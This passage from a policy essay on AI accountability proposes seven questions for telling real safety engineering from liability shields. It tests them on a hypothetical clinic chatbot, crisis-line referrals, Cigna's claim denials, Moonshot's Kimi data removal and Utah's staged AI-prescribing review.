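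Those restrictions protect secrets but weaken the audit, because another expert cannot check a conclusion if the auditor kept no record of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest adopting a practice from company mergers, in which a separate team sees the confidential material and reports only its conclusions. They also describe software that lets an outsider test a model without seeing how it works, and without the company seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

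State officials may see less than the auditor does. Under the Illinois bill as the Senate passed it, the attorney general can ask for the audit report but receives a redacted copy. The New York bill would let officials inspect the complete report, so they could more easily notice if a developer had redacted something merely because it was embarrassing.

Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of AI start-ups, called the Illinois audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. Start-ups with revenue below $500 million do not need an audit. For a company just above that threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue. Kudon also argues that $500 million will seem small as AI companies grow, so the law may eventually reach firms that legislators did not have in mind.

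The cost could be a serious problem if legislators extended the same kind of audit to deployers. A clinic could not pay $300,000 to have someone examine its paperwork, but it could run 300 past cases through its own system. The nurse would need 15 hours to review them at 20 an hour.

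## Criteria for telling safety engineering from a shield, tested on cases

If the clinic ran its system on 300 past cases, it would learn how often the system misses a blood clot, but an injured patient would still not know whether anyone has to explain the mistake to her or pay for it. Judging a safety measure requires questions about both performance and accountability, and the seven below cover both.

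| Question | Source | What the answer bears on |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard:** does the measure act on a named hazard? | ISO/IEC Guide 51 and the engineers' hazard log | Effectiveness |
| **Test:** did anyone measure its effect under real conditions, with a test it could have failed? | Rae and Alexander on probative blindness | Effectiveness |
| **Remaining risk:** does the company state what risk is left, and does a named person accept it? | The ALARP rule and Haddon-Cave's report on the Nimrod | Both |
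| **Outside check:** does someone other than the company set or check the standard? | Bovens's definition of accountability, and the Gujarat experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues | Both, but mainly accountability |
| **Control:** do the people who get the blame have the control? | Elish on moral crumple zones, and Green on human oversight | Both |
| **Learning:** does a failure lead to disclosure and change? | The safety engineers' cycle from hazard to lesson, and Zhu on silent revisions | Both |
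| **Remedy:** can an injured person get an explanation and compensation? | Bovens, and Cooper and colleagues | Accountability |

Most of the questions bear on both effectiveness and accountability because the same fact can affect both. A nurse without enough time catches fewer errors, so her checks are less effective. If the clinic then blames her for the errors she missed, it also escapes some accountability. Fixing a fault makes the next patient safer, and disclosing it lets other people question the clinic about it.

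The important words in the test question are "could have failed". The clinic's records will show that the nurse approved 100% of the answers she passed on. That figure is accurate, but it would be the same if she had read none of them.

The seven answers can't be added up into a score, because a measure could get six good answers and still do nothing if the missing one is about testing. A measure with seven bad answers would be an accountability shield only if a court, a regulator or the public gave the company credit for it.

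### The clinic's nurse and a rule for swollen legs

The questions apply to one measure at a time, because a clinic can have both a good rule and a useless disclaimer. The table compares the nurse's review, as it was when the patient with the swollen calf wrote in, with the rule that would have sent that patient straight to a doctor.

| Question | The nurse's review | The rule for clot symptoms |
|---|---|---|
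| Hazard | Partly. She looked for bad advice in general, and nobody had listed missed clots | Yes, missed blood clots |
| Test | No. When the clinic later planted 40 errors, she caught 12 | Yes, if the clinic tries it on past cases in the patients' own words |
| Remaining risk | No. Nobody had estimated it | Yes, once the clinic's medical director signs for an estimate |
| Outside check | No | Only if someone outside the clinic chooses the test cases |
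| Control | No. She had three minutes and a summary that left out the flight | Mostly. The doctor can examine the leg and order a scan |
| Learning | Not if the clinic just tells her to be more careful | Yes, if the clinic phones patients and reports the clots it missed |
| Remedy | Only if the clinic opens its records to the patient | The same |

The nurse's review is a weak safety measure, and whether it is also a shield depends on how courts treat it. She catches 30% of the chatbot's errors, which reduces both the danger and the number of claims by about 30%. If the record of her approvals also persuades courts to halve the compensation in the remaining cases, the clinic can expect to pay 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of what it would pay without the review. Its expected payout then falls by 65%, more than twice as much as the danger.

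If courts ignore the record, the danger and the clinic's payments both fall by 30%, and the review is only a weak safety measure. If the nurse had the whole conversation and caught 35 of the 40 errors, the danger would fall by 88%, and the same leniency would cut the clinic's payments by 94%. A patient might still object to the leniency, but the clinic would have earned most of its protection by reducing the danger.

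The rule for clot symptoms is better engineering because it takes a decision away from a chatbot and a nurse who both made it badly. But a patient whom the rule fails to protect still needs the records to find out what happened, so the clinic has to deal with the remedy separately.

### Four real measures

There is less evidence about real cases. ChatGPT directs users who mention suicide to a crisis line. At the American health insurer Cigna, doctors signed claim denials that software had prepared. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. In Utah, physicians review prescriptions written by an AI system, and the review becomes less strict in stages. "Unclear" in the table means that there is too little public information to judge.

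| Question | Crisis-line messages | Cigna's sign-off | Moonshot's removal of data | Utah's staged review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Suicide | Wrongly refused claims | Cyberattacks | Unsafe prescriptions |
| Test | Of the replies; the effect on users is unclear | No sign of one | Yes, by the company | Built in, but results are still to come |
| Remaining risk | Unclear | Unclear | Score published, but no named person | No stated limit on harm |
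| Outside check | Beginning, through courts and new laws | Law required a review, but seconds were enough in practice | Of the released model only | Yes, by the state |
| Control | A user in crisis has to act | Almost none | Moonshot loses it at release | Shrinks as the stages advance |
| Learning | Some changes after a lawsuit | Unclear | Only in later models | Required by the state |
| Remedy | Lawsuits, still undecided | Appeals | Very hard to trace the model | Patients keep their right to sue |

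### Crisis-line messages

Researchers can measure whether a crisis message works. In 2019, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock published a randomised trial run on a peer-support app. Some users in crisis received an ordinary referral, while others also went through a short automated exchange about what was stopping them from getting help. Users who had the exchange were about 23% more likely to report using a crisis service afterwards. The trial relied on self-reports and did not measure deaths, but it could have shown that the exchange made no difference. Its result suggests that a phone number alone is not the best available design.

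In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated version of GPT-5 gave the kind of reply the company wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. The danger depends on what the user does next, but these figures measure only what the chatbot writes, which is easier to assess. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals in the Raine case has the same weakness as the clinic's count of approvals.

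The law may encourage such counts. As passed in 2025, California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report, starting in July 2027, how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. A higher number could mean better detection or more users in distress. To learn which, the state would also have to ask what happened after the referrals.

The message might become a shield if a court accepted the number of referrals as proof of sufficient care. The user is also in a poor position to take the blame, because the message works only if a person in crisis calls, which that person may feel unable to do.

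### A doctor with 1.2 seconds per claim

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica in 2023 that Cigna's software picked out claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis, and that the company's doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor cannot check a medical file in that time, so the average is enough to show, without a test using planted errors, that the doctors were generally not checking the files.

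Cigna defended the system as a way to pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. It also pointed out that the review happens after treatment, so it does not keep patients from getting care. That limits the harm to an unexpected bill. The software may have been right in most cases, and the public record does not show how often it was wrong.

But if the refusals were mostly right, that was because of the software. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people with only one option made the most accurate decisions because the AI system had already narrowed their choices to the correct action. Likewise, a good result from a hurried reviewer is little evidence about the reviewer.

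Of the four measures, Cigna's sign-off comes closest to an accountability shield. It let the company say that a doctor had reviewed every refusal, although the doctor had no time to look for errors and so had almost no chance of correcting a wrong refusal. Patients could appeal, but they then had to find the error themselves.

### Moonshot's training data

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at breaking into software during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for succeeding. It removed both from the released version's training and kept ordinary coding tasks.

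The company then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Each got three attempts at exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the source code and a short hint. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth.

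The measure could have failed this test, since the two scores might have been the same. Maier considers such comparisons rare and would like other developers to publish them, but notes that the effect is smaller than Moonshot's presentation suggests.

The test conditions were less realistic than the flaws, because an attacker can make more than three attempts and can retrain a downloaded model on the material that Moonshot left out. An attacker could also use another model. Moonshot reported a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, so the cuts put Kimi slightly behind a model that was already available.

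Outsiders can check only part of this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the released model did about as well on three simulated networks as a leading Anthropic model from June. This confirms that Kimi is still a powerful hacking tool. To check what the cuts achieved, the institute would also need the uncut version.

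For the remaining risk, Moonshot's stated aim is not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). Moonshot considers the 81% acceptable because the best closed models do better. This standard allows more danger whenever those models improve. Neither the press reports nor Maier's analysis names anyone who accepted the risk on the company's behalf.

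Moonshot shows some sign of learning from one model to the next. According to NIST, the American standards agency, British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattack tasks. Moonshot changed the training of the next model, although the public record does not show whether that finding was the reason. The company cannot recall or repair the copies that people have already downloaded. A business that suffers a break-in would have trouble finding out which model the attacker used, let alone getting an explanation from Moonshot.

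The removal therefore looks like real safety engineering with a small measured effect. It would become a shield if a regulator relied on it to treat the model as safe to release.

### Utah's staged review

Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne creams and gels to adults in Utah. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the stages are as follows:

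1. A physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. This stage covers 100 patients.
2. The system issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them daily. This stage covers 500 patients.
3. A physician reviews a sample every week.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a different schedule, with two physicians approving each prescription at the start, weekly reviews in the middle and a monthly sample of at least 10% at the end. The safety protocol attached to the signed agreement binds the company, but a patient who compared the two summaries would not know how often a doctor checks the system.

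The system can move beyond full review only if it agrees with the physicians in at least 95% of cases and never misses a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy, that requires it to block the prescription or refer the patient. According to the office, the system does not advance if it misses a benchmark.

Agreement alone is a weak test. If physicians would turn away only 3% of applicants, a system that gave every applicant the usual cream could agree with them 97% of the time. Physicians who see the system's answer first may also defer to it, which would raise the rate further. The American College of Physicians (ACP) made a similar objection to another Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The ACP argued that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

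Utah has set a higher threshold for a pilot run by Legion Health. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires agreement above 98% over the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. Any of those could still involve a patient who should have gone to hospital.

The rule about hard stops deals with this problem, as long as enough patients have one. If 15 of the first 300 do, a system that misses one such patient in ten would still have a 0.9¹⁵ = 21% chance of catching all 15 and passing.

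Utah's arrangement does best on accountability. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state agency that regulates the field must approve the benchmarks before anyone signs an agreement, with advice from clinical reviewers. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* also lets officials attack the product themselves. If a patient suffers serious harm, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. The office's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also forbids the company to disclaim or limit its liability for physical or medical harm in its terms of use. Nolla must have insurance, or the means to cover claims itself, before it enrols a patient.

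In the Doctronic pilot, Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company as long as the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). This safe harbour is narrow because, like the scheme for American pilots who report their own violations, it limits what the regulator can do but leaves injured people free to sue.

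The system is weaker on control, because a licensed physician's name goes on every prescription, including those in the last stage that no physician has seen. If the company samples 10% of these for review, the named physician also answers for the 90% that no physician has seen. That could be fair if she approved the system's rules and can switch it off, but if she only lends her licence number, she is close to being a moral crumple zone.

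The independence of the outside check is also open to question, because the office has to foster innovation as well as protect the public. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board, which can only advise the state, asked it to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state declined on the ground that a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). However, the state has tightened the pilot since it began. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total before it could leave full review, and now needs 250 in each group of medicines.

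It is too early to judge whether the staged review keeps patients safe. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but its pilot began only in the autumn. After about three months of the older pilot, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page showed no reports of serious safety incidents. Physicians had authorised every request during that time, so the record mainly reflects their work. Outside testers had also found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

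Even full success in Utah would not settle whether the system is a medical device that needed federal review. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, raises this question and points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones.

### Would the company keep the measure for no credit?

Some people would add an eighth question, whether the company would keep the measure if it earned no legal or public credit. If the clinic's managers would delete the disclaimer once courts stopped giving it any weight, they presumably do not believe it protects patients.

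The question leads to wrong answers in both directions. Nolla might well stop paying physicians to approve every acne cream if Utah stopped requiring it, yet the approvals can still protect patients. A sincere clinic manager might keep a red warning for years even though every patient scrolls past it. Much of safety law exists to make companies do what they would not do without a reward or a penalty, so a measure that depends on such an incentive may just show that the law works.

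Motives are also hard to establish. Moonshot may have given up some of its model's ability out of sincere concern or because of government pressure. Baptista reports that the announcement came about a week after China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware, and Constantin describes pressure from Washington as well. The engineers who wanted the cuts may have had different reasons from the executives who approved them. The released model's score of 81% is the same regardless of their motives.

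A company's past conduct is better evidence than guesses about what it would do. If it used a safeguard before anyone asked for one, or uses it in countries that do not require it, it will probably keep the safeguard if the law changes. If it has dropped similar measures as soon as attention moved elsewhere, a regulator should check on the company more often. Either way, someone still has to test whether the safeguard works.

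### Four objections

Outsiders often cannot see enough to answer the seven questions, so some entries for the real cases are "unclear". How much this matters depends on how the answer will be used. An inspector can refuse to count the nurse's review as a safeguard without proving that it is useless. The clinic can test the review by planting 40 errors, which take the nurse two hours to review at her usual speed, and show the inspector the result. A company that asks for leniency or a safe harbour usually holds the evidence, so missing evidence can fairly count against its request.

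It would be much less fair to conclude from the same silence that the company was careless. A court deciding whether to make someone pay needs more than an unanswered question, unless the company has refused an order to disclose what it knows.

The objection that the criteria will become a new checklist is partly right. A company could appoint a risk owner with no authority, plant errors that anyone would notice, and hire a friend to confirm the result. Michael Power's work on auditing gives good reason to expect this. Assessors can make such evasion harder by asking for details instead of a yes or no, such as how many planted errors the nurse caught, who chose them, and when the risk owner last refused to accept a risk. They can also change the planted errors without warning. But a determined company can get around any wording of the questions, which is a good reason not to grant immunity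 to every company that answers yes to all seven.

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which is a problem for any judgement made after an accident. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked participants whether a city should take a precaution against a flood. Three quarters of those who decided in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution. Among those who reviewed parallel evidence after a flood had happened, a majority found the city negligent for not taking it. A procedure designed to counter the bias made no significant difference.

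An assessor who knows about the patient's blood clot will therefore tend to find the clinic's precautions inadequate. The criteria reduce this tendency, but don't remove it, by directing attention to records from before the accident, such as the hazard log, the test results and the signed acceptance of risk. Suppose the clinic had good evidence that it would miss one clot every twenty years on average, and it missed one in its third year. The chance of at least one miss by then was about 14%, so the accident is only weak evidence against the estimate. The clinic could also ask a doctor to assess its precautions from a file that omits what happened to the patient.

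Knowing the outcome can also mislead an assessor in a company's favour. For 30 years, people took the Nimrod's record as proof that it was safe. An assessor should ask a clinic that has never had an accident the same questions.

Small firms have a fair complaint if every safety measure needs a large file of evidence, but some of the answers cost little. The clinic can name the person who accepts the remaining risk at no cost. A doctor from another practice could choose the planted errors and count how many the nurse catches. The clinic can also refuse to buy the model unless the developer provides the facts that only the developer knows.

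Under Utah's approach, the state takes on some of the cost because its officials and outside reviewers examine each product before a pilot starts. Participants still have to show that they have the expertise, money and insurance to run the pilot. Nolla accepted these terms for a service that starts at $4.99 a month, but other start-ups might not be able to.

The amount of evidence required should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A chatbot that books appointments needs little evidence, and a small clinic could reasonably answer most of the questions in an afternoon. A chatbot that tells patients whether a swollen leg is serious needs much more, because a missed clot is just as dangerous in a small clinic as in a large hospital. A clinic that cannot afford to find out how many clots its system misses can still use the chatbot to book appointments and have a doctor answer questions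 about swollen legs.
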